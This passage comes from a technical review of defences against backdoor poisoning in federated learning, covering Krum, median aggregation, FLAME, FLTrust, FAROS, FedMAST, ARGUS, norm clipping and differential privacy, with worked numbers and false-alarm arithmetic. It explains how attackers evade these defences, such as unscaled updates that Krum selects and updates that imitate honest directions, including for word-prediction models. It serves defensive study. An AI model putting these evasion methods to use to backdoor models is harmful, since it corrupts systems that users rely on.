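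Li and colleagues tested seven detectors, including their own, on three image datasets with one malicious client. With α = 0.9, an established detector called FLAME caught more than 95% of malicious updates on two of the datasets, but with α = 0.3 it caught fewer than 10%. In the researchers' own method, the server plants a harmless marker in the global model and checks whether it survives each client's training, rather than comparing updates with one another. Training a backdoor tends to erase the marker. This method caught more than 95% of malicious updates at every level of heterogeneity and flagged fewer than 10.5% of honest ones.

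*Defending the Edge* (2025) reports similar failures for a Neurotoxin attack on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.2. The attack succeeded 48% to 89% of the time against three established defences, and 1.7% of the time against the paper's own defence. But that defence also weakened when client data became even less alike. The average success rate of eight attacks against it rose from 1.9% with α = 0.2 to 7.6% with α = 0.1, and three of the attacks reached 13% to 19%. *FedBAP* (2025) also found that most existing defences did significantly worse as heterogeneity increased, while its own defence remained effective.

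Each of these comparisons comes from researchers promoting their own defence, so the exact figures for rival methods warrant some caution. The general pattern is more credible because several groups found it using different attacks and datasets.

Detectors can also fail by rejecting honest clients. Subramanian and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with the mild setting of α = 0.9. Their own detector rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack, while existing detectors rejected between 18% and 65%. The worst result came from a detector that inspects the direction of updates, tested against an attack that imitates the direction of honest ones. It rejected 65% of honest updates but only 46% of malicious ones, which is worse than rejecting updates at random. With α between 0.3 and 0.7, their own detector kept the attack success rate at about 2% but rejected 24% to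 29% of honest updates.

However, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports reliable detection of four kinds of attack on highly heterogeneous data, with 10 to 40% of clients malicious. The paper also treats false alarms as less critical in practice when most clients are honest. A large honest majority does make the loss of a few honest clients easier to tolerate, but it also means that most alarms are false.

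### Most alarms are false when attackers are rare

Suppose the server receives 1,000 updates, one of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, which is better than most of the detectors above. It flags 0.05 × 999 ≈ 50 honest clients, and probably the malicious one as well. An operator who picks one of the flagged clients at random has about a 2% chance of finding the attacker.

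In general, if a share p of updates is malicious, the detector catches a share d of them, and it flags a share f of honest updates, then

honest updates flagged per malicious update caught = f(1 − p) / (dp)

The table applies this to the same detector (d = 0.95, f = 0.05) with different shares of malicious updates.

| Malicious share of updates | Honest updates flagged per malicious one caught | Chance that a flagged update is malicious |
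|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.08 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 53 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 526,000 | 0.0002% |

The first two rows match the range in the experiments on learnable aggregation weights, and the last row describes a single malicious phone among the keyboard's ten million. A detector can look precise in a laboratory test and be almost useless for identifying attackers on a real system. If one update in 1,000 is malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the flagged updates to be malicious.

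The operator could wait for a client to be flagged several times before acting. If false alarms were independent, an honest client would have only about a one in 8,000 chance of being flagged three times in a row. But the operator has few chances to recheck a phone that takes part once in 10,000 rounds. False alarms are also not independent, because some honest clients are flagged almost every time.

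### Who the false alarms fall on

If the server wrongly rejected a random 5% of honest updates in each round, it would do little harm, because the remaining updates would reflect much the same mix of data.

In practice, false alarms are concentrated among a few clients. Across Subramanian and colleagues' six main experiments, the detector rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall but 69.2% of those from five clients. These five sent 6.5% of the honest updates and accounted for a third of all false alarms. In the experiment with α = 0.3, the detector rejected 83% of the updates from the five worst-affected clients and 19% of those from other honest clients. An operator who banned clients after repeated alarms would have banned these five early.

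The researchers checked whether the mix of classes explained this, but the five clients' mix was about as even as everyone else's. Their most common class made up 43% of their pictures, compared with 46% on average. An operator therefore can't rely on a simple description of the data to predict which clients will suffer. Subramanian and colleagues suggest adjusting the detector to each client's normal behaviour, which might reduce the problem but requires the server to recognise the same client across rounds.

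*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that classical robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly members of minority groups. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that defences against attacks are "not neutral", and that federated learning can undervalue or exclude clients whose rare data the model may need. For a keyboard model, these clients could be people who write in a regional dialect or use the vocabulary of an unusual trade. If the server regularly rejects their updates, the model will learn little from them and keep giving them poor suggestions. They may not know why, since their phones still train and send updates as usual.

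This harm will barely lower overall accuracy, for the same reason that a backdoor barely lowers it. If dialect speakers are 1% of users and the keyboard's accuracy for them falls from 20% to 10%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. In the α = 0.3 experiment, where the detector rejected about a quarter of all honest updates, main-task accuracy was 95.7% before the attack and 95.3% in the final round. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) covers both wrongly rejected minority clients and malicious updates that pass for honest outliers. It recommends that researchers report the differences between clients alongside accuracy and attack success rate.

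Rejecting unusual clients can even help the attacker, because some of them may hold correctly labelled examples that would gradually remove the backdoor. Krum, for example, never used the updates from honest clients that had pictures of Southwest planes.

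## How well do robust aggregation and backdoor detectors work?

Krum and several other robust aggregation rules are older than research on backdoors in federated learning. Their designers wanted to train a model on many machines even if some crashed, sent random numbers or tried to ruin the result. Newer defences target backdoors directly, and most try to find the malicious updates and leave them out of the average. Both kinds reduce the attack success rate to below 10% in many published tests, but a defence that stops one attack can fail completely against another.

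### Krum and the median on five updates

Suppose one attacker and four honest clients send updates for a model with three weights. To plant the backdoor, the attacker must raise the third weight by 0.5, and the honest clients have no reason to change that weight. The attacker trains the update (2, 2, 0.5) and multiplies it by five, as in model replacement.

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the two closest updates | Krum score |
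|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 0) | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| B | (2, 1, 0) | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| C | (2, 3, 0) | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| D | (4, 2, 0) | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| Attacker | (10, 10, 2.5) | 106.25 and 119.25 | 225.5 |

Plain averaging gives (3.8, 3.6, 0.5), which contains the whole backdoor.

To use Krum, the operator assumes that at most f of the n updates are malicious. The server measures the squared distance between every two updates and scores each update by summing its n − f − 2 smallest distances. It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the rule requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so tolerating one attacker takes at least five updates. With five updates and f = 1, each score sums two distances, and client A's update has the lowest score.

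The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately. For the first weight, the server sorts the values 1, 2, 2, 4 and 10 and takes the middle one, 2. Doing the same for the other two weights gives (2, 2, 0), which no client sent. The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately, but it drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, giving about (2.7, 2.3, 0). All three rules stop the scaled attack.

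### Convergence is also what the attacker wants

An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum can leave out the scaling. The unscaled update (2, 2, 0.5) lies in the middle of the honest ones and scores 2.5, while the honest clients score 3.25, 3.25, 3.25 and 9.25, so Krum selects the malicious update. The server applies it without averaging, so the third weight rises by the full 0.5, compared with 0.1 under plain averaging. The median still leaves the weight at 0.

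This doesn't contradict the proof in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), the paper that introduced Krum. The proof allows for Krum selecting a malicious update, but shows that such an update can't be much further from the honest ones than they are from one another, so the model still moves in roughly the right direction and training converges. A backdoor attacker also wants training to converge, since nobody would use a model that doesn't work. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore say that these rules protect convergence but not integrity.

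In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, honest updates were widely scattered, and a backdoored model close to the current global model landed in the densest region. Krum was very likely to select the model of an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of the clients. Krum also weakens privacy, because the next global model is one client's local model, and others can partly reconstruct that client's data from it.

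Even the convergence proof needs honest clients to agree closely. Let μ be the average honest update and V the average squared distance of an honest update from μ. The condition is

2 · (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)) · V < |μ|²

For n = 5 and f = 1, the condition becomes 18V < |μ|², so the typical deviation √V must be less than 24% of the length of μ. The four honest updates in the example look similar, but their deviation is about 43%. With 1,000 clients and one attacker, the limit falls to about 2%. If 1,000 honest updates are at right angles to one another, their deviation is about 30 times the length of their average. Clients with heterogeneous data therefore fall far short of meeting the condition.

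The theory behind the median has a similar gap. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) bounds the error of training with the trimmed mean, apart from logarithmic factors, by

b/√s + 1/√(sk)

where b is the malicious share of the machines, k the number of machines and s the number of examples on each. The median has a slightly weaker bound. In both, the damage from attackers shrinks as each machine gets more data, which makes sense if all the data come from the same source, because larger samples resemble one another more. But two phone owners don't write more alike just because each of them writes more. The bound also concerns overall error, which a backdoor barely affects.

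### What the median costs without an attack

Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that median-based aggregation protects against model replacement, but it made their word-prediction model less accurate even with no attackers. After convergence, the model's accuracy was 16.2% with the median, about one-sixth lower than the 19.3% it reached with ordinary averaging.

The third weight in the example suggests a reason. Suppose it belongs to a rare word, and the client sending the higher value belongs to an honest user who types the word every day. The other four clients' users never typed it, so those clients send 0, the median is 0, and the model doesn't learn the word. The same can happen to any word typed on fewer than half of the phones selected for that round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue more generally that rules limiting updates that differ from the majority's produce poor models when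 users are diverse.

### Multi-Krum in recent tests

Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of keeping one, and it is still a standard baseline. Four recent studies tested it on CIFAR-10 and got quite different results. Lian and colleagues used unscaled pixel-pattern poisoning, and Subramanian and colleagues used an attack that concentrates on a few layers and imitates honest updates. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three published attacks. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) studied decentralised training, in which clients exchange models without a server.

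| Study and attack | Attack success with plain averaging | Attack success with Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, model replacement | 65.2% | 2.9% |
| Lian and colleagues, unscaled pixel pattern | 87.0% | 9.4% |
| Biswas and colleagues, pixel pattern | 72.4% | 15.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, scaled update kept close to the global model | 13.9% | 26.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare inputs, update kept close to the global model | 63.7% | 56.7% |
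| Subramanian and colleagues, imitation of honest updates | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Multi-Krum worked well when the malicious update was far from the honest ones. It did little or nothing when the attacker kept the update close to them, and in one case it roughly doubled the attack success rate. The paper by Hu and colleagues gives the rate with Multi-Krum in that case as 26.8% in its table and 46.8% in its text, both higher than the rate with no defence.

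### Grouping, clipping and noise

FLAME, published in 2022, combines three steps. First, the server compares the directions of the clients' models and groups similar ones. It keeps the largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients, and drops the rest. Second, it finds the median length of all the updates and shrinks every longer one to that length. In the five-client example, the median length is 3.6, so a scaled malicious update that got into the large group would shrink from 14.4 to 3.6. Third, the server adds random noise to the global model to weaken what remains of the backdoor. FLAME requires the server to see every client's model and assumes that most clients in the round are honest, but the server needs no data of its own.

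In Lian and colleagues' tests, with four malicious clients among 100, FLAME kept the success rate of the whole trigger below 2% on two easy datasets, handwritten digits and clothing. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 27.7%. Main-task accuracy there was 81.5%, about five points lower than with FLTrust, the defence described next.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 against the split-trigger attack, which succeeded 89.5% of the time. Lian and colleagues had measured only 8.8% for the split trigger. FLAME accepted a similar share of malicious updates in both studies, 16% and 17% respectively. But Subramanian and colleagues had four malicious clients in every round, so about 0.63 malicious updates per round got through. Lian and colleagues selected clients at random and averaged 0.4 malicious clients per round, so about 0.07 malicious updates got through. The studies also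 differed in other ways, including the network, but the nearly tenfold difference in accepted malicious updates probably explains much of the gap in attack success.

A detection rate is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how many malicious updates the server received. Many papers leave this unclear. Lian and colleagues checked how 15 papers, 11 of them on defences, used the split-trigger attack. Eight of the 15 do not state whether the malicious clients took part in every round or had to wait to be selected.

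### Comparison with a clean reference

Krum and FLAME judge updates by comparing them with one another, so enough malicious clients can shift the standard. FLTrust, first published in 2020, uses a standard that clients can't influence. The server holds a small clean dataset and trains on it in every round to produce a reference update r. It gives each client's update u a trust score:

trust = max(0, cos(u, r))

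The server gives a trust score of zero to any update at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the reference update r. It rescales every update to the length of r and averages them, weighted by trust score.

Suppose FLTrust's reference update in the five-client example is (2, 2, 0). The honest clients get trust scores between 0.95 and 0.98. The attacker's scaled update, (10, 10, 2.5), gets the highest score, 0.985, because the attacker has learned the main task well and the backdoor is a small part of the update. FLTrust does not detect the backdoor, but its rescaling removes the benefit of scaling up the update. It shortens the malicious update to (1.97, 1.97, 0.49), so averaging raises the third weight by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

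Lian and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, FLTrust accepted 64% of the malicious updates, far more than FLAME did, but the attack success rate was lower, at 20.6%. Main-task accuracy was 86.5%.

The difficulty is the clean dataset. Lian and colleagues gave the server 100 images, which is easy when everyone uses the same benchmark. Hu and colleagues object that keeping such a dataset conflicts with the purpose of federated learning and is hard in practice. A keyboard company could collect donated text, but people who write like the donors would then get higher trust scores, and someone who writes in a dialect might get a score near zero. Heterogeneity could also make the scores unreliable. If honest updates are almost at right angles to one another, most are presumably also almost at right angles to the reference, so small accidental differences would determine how much each client counts.

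### Inspection of direction

AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu introduced in 2025, examines direction in more detail. The server checks how well each update agrees with the overall direction of training. It then takes the weights that the update changes most and checks how many of them move in the same direction, up or down, as in the majority of clients' updates. If the majority raises four of these weights and lowers a fifth, an update that lowers all five agrees on only one. The server drops updates whose agreement is unusual on either measure. The server needs to see every update, but it doesn't need clean data or long records of each client.

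Independent results for AlignIns are poor. Subramanian and colleagues found that three attacks succeeded against it between 90% and 100% of the time, with three or four malicious clients among the ten in each round. One of these attacks aligns its updates layer by layer with honest directions, so it targets what AlignIns measures. The split-trigger attack wasn't designed to do this but still succeeded 90% of the time. However, the researchers were testing AlignIns as a competitor to their own defence, and the settings they chose may not have suited it.

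Hu and colleagues' defence, FAROS, also compares updates by direction but first exaggerates the differences between them. The server scales every update to a standard length and raises each weight's change to a power φ, keeping its sign. With φ = 2, changes of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger is nine times the smaller instead of three times. The server then finds a core group of updates that are most similar to the others, averages them, and keeps the updates closest in direction to that average. The defence requires most clients in the round to be honest.

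FAROS chooses φ anew in each round:

φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) · e^(−kD)

Here D measures how much the updates differ in direction, and φ_max and k are fixed settings. If the updates are similar, φ is large and the server looks for subtle differences. If they are scattered, φ approaches 1 and the exaggeration disappears. This is meant to spare honest clients with unusual data, but it also makes FAROS less sensitive, which benefits an attacker.

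In the paper's table, FAROS kept the success rates of three attacks between 0.5% and 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, with data split fairly unevenly across clients (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4). Its improvement over the defence it builds on is less certain, because the paper reports two success rates for the rare-input attack on CIFAR-10, 2.7% in the table and 4.7% in the text. The older defence's rate was 5.1%. The researchers also didn't test an attack designed to evade FAROS.

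### Many signals at once

FedMAST, which Subramanian and colleagues published in September 2026, takes 22 measurements of each update, including its length, its direction and the share of the change that falls in the last layer. The server converts each measurement x into a score relative to the other clients in the round:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the clients' values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the values follow a bell curve.

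The server then applies three tests. The first looks for measurements with extreme scores, and the second compares the update with a record of previously accepted updates. The third uses four pairs of measurements that should fit together, and combines the two scores in each pair as √(z₁² + z₂²). The idea is that an attacker who makes one measurement look normal tends to disturb its partner. Two scores of 2.5 would each pass a limit of 3, but their combined score is about 3.5. The server normally rejects an update that fails at least two of the three tests.

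A further test tracks each client over time, because some attacks change the structure of the layers only slightly but always in the same way. The server keeps a running score for each client, weighting the old score 70% and the new evidence 30%, and can reject a client once it has taken part five times. If a round still looks suspicious after these tests, the server combines the remaining updates with the coordinate-wise median.

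Subramanian and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and report an average attack success rate of 1.51% and an average main-task accuracy of 94.84%. These averages cover all 200 rounds of each run, including some before the attack began, but the success rates reported for the attack period alone are just as low, between 1.1% and 1.5% for three of the attacks. A clean model gives the attacker's label by mistake at about the same rate. When half of the clients in each round were malicious, the average attack success rate rose to 8.2%, and the rate in the final round was 14.3%.

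This requires the server to see each update and recognise the same client from one round to the next. In the main experiments, the server also started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds. Without that record, an attack that began in the first round succeeded about 20% of the time for two rounds, after which the server rejected every malicious update.

Tracking clients over time worked well because each of the 100 clients took part about 20 times. Tracking matters most against the attack that imitates honest directions. Without it, that attack's success rate rose from 1.2% to 24.1%, and the server caught only 30% of malicious updates instead of nearly all of them. The operator of the keyboard with ten million phones would probably get results closer to those without tracking, because a phone would need about 50,000 rounds to take part five times.

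The same test may also explain why some honest clients are wrongly rejected. It flags clients whose running score is above the 85th percentile, unless that percentile is below a fixed minimum. When the percentile is above the minimum, the test flags about 15% of the clients with enough history, even if all of them are honest.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) describes a related defence that combines a statistical search for outliers with a reputation score for each client, and gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. The researchers report attack success rates of 1.1% to 11% on traffic signs. This defence also depends on observing the same clients over many rounds.

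### Asking the neighbours

In decentralised training, each client sends its model to a few neighbours and averages the models it receives. No one sees all the updates, so a client has few models to compare a suspicious one with. Biswas and colleagues propose ARGUS, a defence that examines what a model does instead of how its weights differ from those of other models.

Each client runs a trigger inversion, similar to Neural Cleanse, on every model it receives, using at most one of its own pictures per class. If it finds a patch that works as a trigger, it compares results with the sender's other neighbours and rejects the model only if enough of them found a similar patch.

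The second step works because false alarms differ from client to client. An honest client with mostly cat pictures may send a model that favours "cat", and a neighbour can find a patch that makes the model label other pictures as cats. But the patch depends on the neighbour's own pictures, so two neighbours usually find different ones. When the model has a real backdoor, they both tend to find the attacker's pattern. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, clients that relied only on their own search rejected 82% of the models they received. When they checked with neighbours, they rejected 14%, about the same as a hypothetical defence that knew which clients were attackers.

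The ARGUS tests used 16 clients with three neighbours each. Two clients were malicious. They knew about ARGUS's checks, vouched for each other and tried to incriminate honest clients. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 72.4% to 1.7%, and on less evenly divided data from 78.0% to 6.9%. Accuracy stayed within five points of a hypothetical perfect defence on all three datasets.

Biswas and colleagues claim that ARGUS's advantage over other defences grows as clients' data becomes more heterogeneous. Their main results don't clearly show this. On CIFAR-10, its lead over Multi-Krum was 13.4 points when the data was spread more evenly across clients and 10.9 when it was spread less evenly, with large variation between runs. Biswas and colleagues also acknowledge that ARGUS can't find semantic triggers.

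### How good is the evidence?

| Defence | What the defender must see | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Every update | An upper limit on the number of attackers |
| Coordinate-wise median | Every client's value for each weight | An honest majority |
| FLAME | Every client's model | An honest majority |
| FLTrust | Every update | A small clean dataset |
| AlignIns | Every update | Mostly honest clients |
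| FAROS | Every update | An honest majority |
| FedMAST | Every update and which client sent it | A record of accepted updates |
| ARGUS | The neighbours' models | Local data and enough honest neighbours |

Ordinary secure aggregation rules out all the defences in the table that run on a server.

The results for FedMAST, FAROS and ARGUS come from the people who designed them. FLAME, FLTrust and AlignIns have been tested by outsiders, but often by designers of rival defences. Lian and colleagues are the most neutral testers here, since they weren't promoting a defence, but their attackers didn't try to avoid detection. They also had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence runs because a bug in their first program passed some of the network's internal statistics through the defences as if they were ordinary weights. A similar bug could explain a published failure of someone else's defence.

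Only Subramanian et al. and Biswas et al. tested their new defences against attackers who knew how they worked, and both teams chose the attacks themselves. All these recent tests used images, and most used artificial patterns as triggers, so they provide little evidence about a keyboard backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase.

### Is an imperfect detector worth having?

A defender can argue that a detector that misses some malicious updates still makes an attack harder. If it catches a share d of them, the attacker must send 1/(1 − d) times as many to get the same number accepted. A detector that catches half doubles the number of phones an attacker needs, for example from 400,000 to 800,000, and one that catches 95% multiplies it by 20.

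Avoiding detection also weakened attacks in tests by Hu and colleagues. With plain averaging and no defence, ordinary model replacement succeeded 65.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.9% when the attacker kept the scaled update close to the global model. On handwritten digits, the same constraint lowered the rate from 95.7% to 53.2%.

Evading detection doesn't always make an attack much harder or less effective. The attack that Subramanian and colleagues designed to avoid FedMAST still succeeded 99.8% of the time under plain averaging, so disguising its updates as honest had reduced its success there by almost nothing. Much of the work also falls to whoever first finds a way to evade a detector, since later attackers can reuse the method. Honest clients, meanwhile, are worse off in every round in which the server rejects their updates.

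The defenders' argument is strongest for defenses against model replacement, because a server can remove or shrink the scaled updates with little harm to honest clients. It is weaker for detectors that reject a quarter of honest updates when there may be no attackers.

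## Does limiting each client's influence work better than detection?

A server can also leave open the question of who is malicious and limit how far any one client can move the global model. Norm clipping shrinks every update longer than a fixed bound M to length M. If u is a client's update and |u| its length, the server uses

u / max(1, |u|/M)

If the maximum update length M is 3, an update of length 2 passes unchanged, and an update of length 12 shrinks to a quarter of its size but keeps its direction. Someone who writes in an unusual way and sends an update of length 6 still contributes at half strength, whereas a detector might reject that update.

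### How a bound slows model replacement

Suppose 30 clients count equally in a round's average and the server clips each update to a maximum length of M = 3. One client can then move the global model by at most M/30 = 0.1. If the attacker's backdoored model is 1.5 away from the current global model, the attacker needs at least 15 rounds, or 15 malicious clients in the same round, to reach it. Without clipping, the attacker could multiply the difference by 30, send an update of length 45 and replace the global model in one round.

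This works only if the server weights all clients equally. If it weights them by the number of examples they report, and one client claims 10,000 while the other 29 report 100 each, that client makes up 78% of the average and can move the model by 0.78M. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, uses equal weights for this reason.

Clipping narrows the gap between model poisoning and data poisoning, because most of the model poisoner's advantage came from scaling up its updates. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model poisoners multiplied their updates by 100. If clipping limits updates to length 3 and a data poisoner's update has length 2, a model poisoner's update can be at most 1.5 times as long. The model poisoner can still train for longer and coordinate several clients, but both kinds of attacker now need many clients or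 many rounds.

A bound limits only the attacker's speed. Whether it stops the backdoor depends on how strongly honest training pulls the model back. Suppose one of the m clients in every round is malicious and pushes as hard as the bound allows, while honest training undoes a fraction h of the distance covered so far. The two effects balance when the global model has moved

M / (mh)

from its clean position. With m = 30 and h = 0.1, the model settles at a distance of 1.0 if M = 3, 1.7 if M = 5 and 3.3 if M = 10. A backdoor at a distance of 1.5 is out of reach with the first bound and within reach with the other two. But if h is only 0.01, the server would have to lower the bound below 0.45 to keep the model short of 1.5. If honest updates typically have a length of 1 or 2, such a bound would shorten nearly all of them. The numbers are invented, but they show why a small change in the bound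 can decide the outcome on one task, while on another no usable bound is tight enough.

### The digit experiments

Sun and colleagues tested clipping in 2019 on EMNIST digits written by 3,383 people. Each client held one person's digits, roughly 100 images, and the server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain people's sevens as ones. When the attacker targeted 30 people, the backdoor covered around 300 images. In earlier experiments, honest clients had no examples of the backdoor, but here they could hold the same sevens with the correct label.

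The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the bound on update length and uses it fully. One malicious client took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all clients. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the server seldom had to shorten an honest update. A bound of 5 did not stop the attack. Combining a bound of 5 with a little random noise on every weight did help, and again reduced main-task accuracy only slightly.

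How much noise they added is unclear. The text gives 0.025 as the variance, while a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.16, more than six times the caption's figure.

Success also dropped once fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. The main text compares only 3.3% and 0.33%, or about 112 and 11 of the 3,383 people, so 1% is a rough mark rather than a measured threshold. Raising the number of targeted writers from 10 to 50 weakened the attack as well. The attacker then had to make the model misclassify more styles of handwriting, and honest clients had more correctly labelled examples to counteract the attacker's.

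Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing the bound or the noise. They also warn that an attack stronger than theirs may be possible within a bound, especially if the attacker can plan over several rounds.

### Backdoors in word prediction

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried clipping and noise a year earlier, on next-word prediction with Reddit posts, with less encouraging results. Their server selected 1,000 clients per round and told all of them the bound, so the attacker knew it. With 50 malicious clients among them, the attacker could plant some of the backdoors in a single round. Bounds low enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary predictions.

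The attack worked much better for some trigger sentences than for others, perhaps because some backdoored models are farther from the global model. With a bound of 15, fifty malicious clients can together move the global model by up to 50 × 15/1,000 = 0.75. The malicious updates for "pasta from Astoria is" had lengths of 37, 53 and 90, depending on the word the attacker wanted. Those updates were scaled up by a factor of 80, so the backdoored models were about 0.47, 0.67 and 1.1 from the global model. Fifty clients can therefore reach the models for "amazing" and "delicious", but not the one for "palatable". The lengths come from a separate experiment, so this is only a rough check.

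### Clipping and noise as differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on one participant. In its central form, the server clips every update, averages them and adds noise to the average. For any outcome A of the training,

P(A with the client) ≤ e^ε · P(A without the client) + δ

where ε sets the strength of the limit (smaller is stronger) and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

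The limit applies to malicious clients as well as honest ones. Suppose that without a malicious client, the final model has a 0.1% chance of containing the backdoor. If ε = 3 and δ is negligible, one malicious client can raise that chance to at most about 2%, because e³ is about 20. With two malicious clients, the exponent doubles and the maximum rises to about 40%. With three, the bound exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer gives any guarantee. Only experiments can show whether the limit protects against larger groups.

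In the local form, each client adds the noise itself while it trains. This protects individual records in the client's data, and the clients don't have to trust the server.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compared both forms of differential privacy with the clipping and noise of Sun and colleagues. The digit experiments had 2,400 clients, with 24 per round, and the trigger was a single white pixel. The Reddit experiments had 51,548 clients, with about ten per round, and the triggers were three sentences about London, one of which ended in the attacker's word "aggressive". One client in every round was malicious. The results are approximate, and the Reddit success rates are ranges across the three sentences.

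| Defence | Digits, attack success | Digits, main task | Reddit, attack success | Reddit, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% | 78–83% | 19% |
| Clipping (bound 5 for digits, 10 for Reddit) | 37% | 90% | 60–70% | 20% |
| The same clipping with a little noise | 16% | 90% | 55–60% | 17% |
| Local differential privacy (ε = 3 and 1.7) | 10% | 62% | 43–55% | 15% |
| Central differential privacy (ε = 3 and 1.2) | 6% | 78% | 39–50% | 16% |

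Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping, but on the digits, that depends on the clipping bound. With a bound of 3, which they also tested, clipping cut the attack's success rate to 7% and left main-task accuracy at about 90%. Central differential privacy lowered the success rate by one more percentage point but reduced accuracy by twelve points.

On Reddit, central differential privacy reduced the success rate most, but the backdoor still worked 39% to 50% of the time. Naseri and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy there very small, but it was three points out of 19, about the same relative loss as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found with median aggregation. In sorting tweets by sentiment, central differential privacy cut the success rate from 95% to 15%, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 55%, which is barely better than chance if positive and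 negative tweets are equally common.

Another weakness of local differential privacy is that a malicious client can skip the noise. When honest clients added noise and attackers did not, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. Naseri and colleagues explain that noise and clipping restrict what honest clients can learn, so a client that ignores them has more influence on the average. Local noise can therefore limit data poisoners, whose software still adds it, but it helps model poisoners who skip it.

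Adding only a little noise, as Sun and colleagues did, provides no meaningful privacy. Privacy loss accumulates over rounds, and by the simplest way of counting, 300 rounds with a loss of ε each add up to 300ε.

### Why the conclusions differ

The favorable and unfavorable results mostly come from different tasks. On digit classification, a tight bound stopped the backdoor in both studies that tried one. On Reddit sentences, backdoors still worked despite clipping in both studies, except at settings that damaged the model.

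The strength of the honest pull, h in the formula above, probably explains much of this. Every client in the digit experiments trains on much the same ten digits, so honest updates keep correcting the weights that a backdoor for sevens relies on. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, honest clients could even hold correctly labelled examples of the images under attack. In a word-prediction model, by contrast, few honest updates change the weights behind a rare phrase, so a clipped attack loses little of its progress between rounds.

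The same difference probably affects how much the defence harms the model's performance. All clients help teach the model what a seven looks like, so this shared signal remains after clipping and noise. Only a few clients teach it an unusual word, so noise obscures their contribution more easily.

The share of malicious clients doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement, since it was 3.3% in the digit experiments of Sun and colleagues and 5% in those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The bounds on update length (3 and 15) can't be compared directly, because the length of an update depends on the network and the training settings.

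### A guarantee that covers only small changes

*CRFL* (2021) was the first method to use clipping and noise to give a formal guarantee against backdoors in federated learning. The server averages the updates, scales down the global model's weights if their norm exceeds a limit, and adds noise to them. To classify an input, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. For each input, the method also calculates a radius within which the attacker's changes to the training data don't change the result of the vote.

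This guarantee, called certified robustness, means that the model's predictions match a clean model's as long as the changes stay within the radius. The clean model can itself be wrong.

A simplified calculation shows why such a radius tends to be small. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies vote "car", and the noise on each weight has standard deviation σ. If an attack shifts the model's weights by a distance s, the share that votes "car" can fall at most to

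Φ(2.33 − s/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(2.33) = 0.99. "Car" is certain to keep its majority only while s < 2.33σ. In one test of CRFL, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) used σ = 0.001, for which the limit is about 0.002. In the clipping example with 30 clients, one malicious client could move the global model by 0.1 in a single round, more than 40 times as far. CRFL's real certificate follows changes in the data through the whole training process, so its radius is not 2.33σ, but it too depends on the noise.

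More noise widens the radius but damages the model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* also tested CRFL with increasing noise against an attack called F3BA. The amount of noise that stopped the attack in most rounds reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half.

### Enforcing a bound on updates the server can't see

The server has to measure an update to clip it, and secure aggregation prevents that. The server could ask clients to clip their own updates, which a data poisoner's unmodified software would do, but a model poisoner could ignore the request. Sun and colleagues pointed to range proofs as a solution in 2019, when efficient versions for federated learning were still a research problem.

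A range proof is a kind of zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *VFEFL* (2025) lists the properties such a proof needs: a true statement passes (completeness), a false one has a negligible chance of passing (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing about the secret behind the statement (zero knowledge).

The client first sends the server a commitment to its update, which hides the numbers in the update and prevents the client from changing them later. The client then proves that the squares of these numbers add up to at most M².

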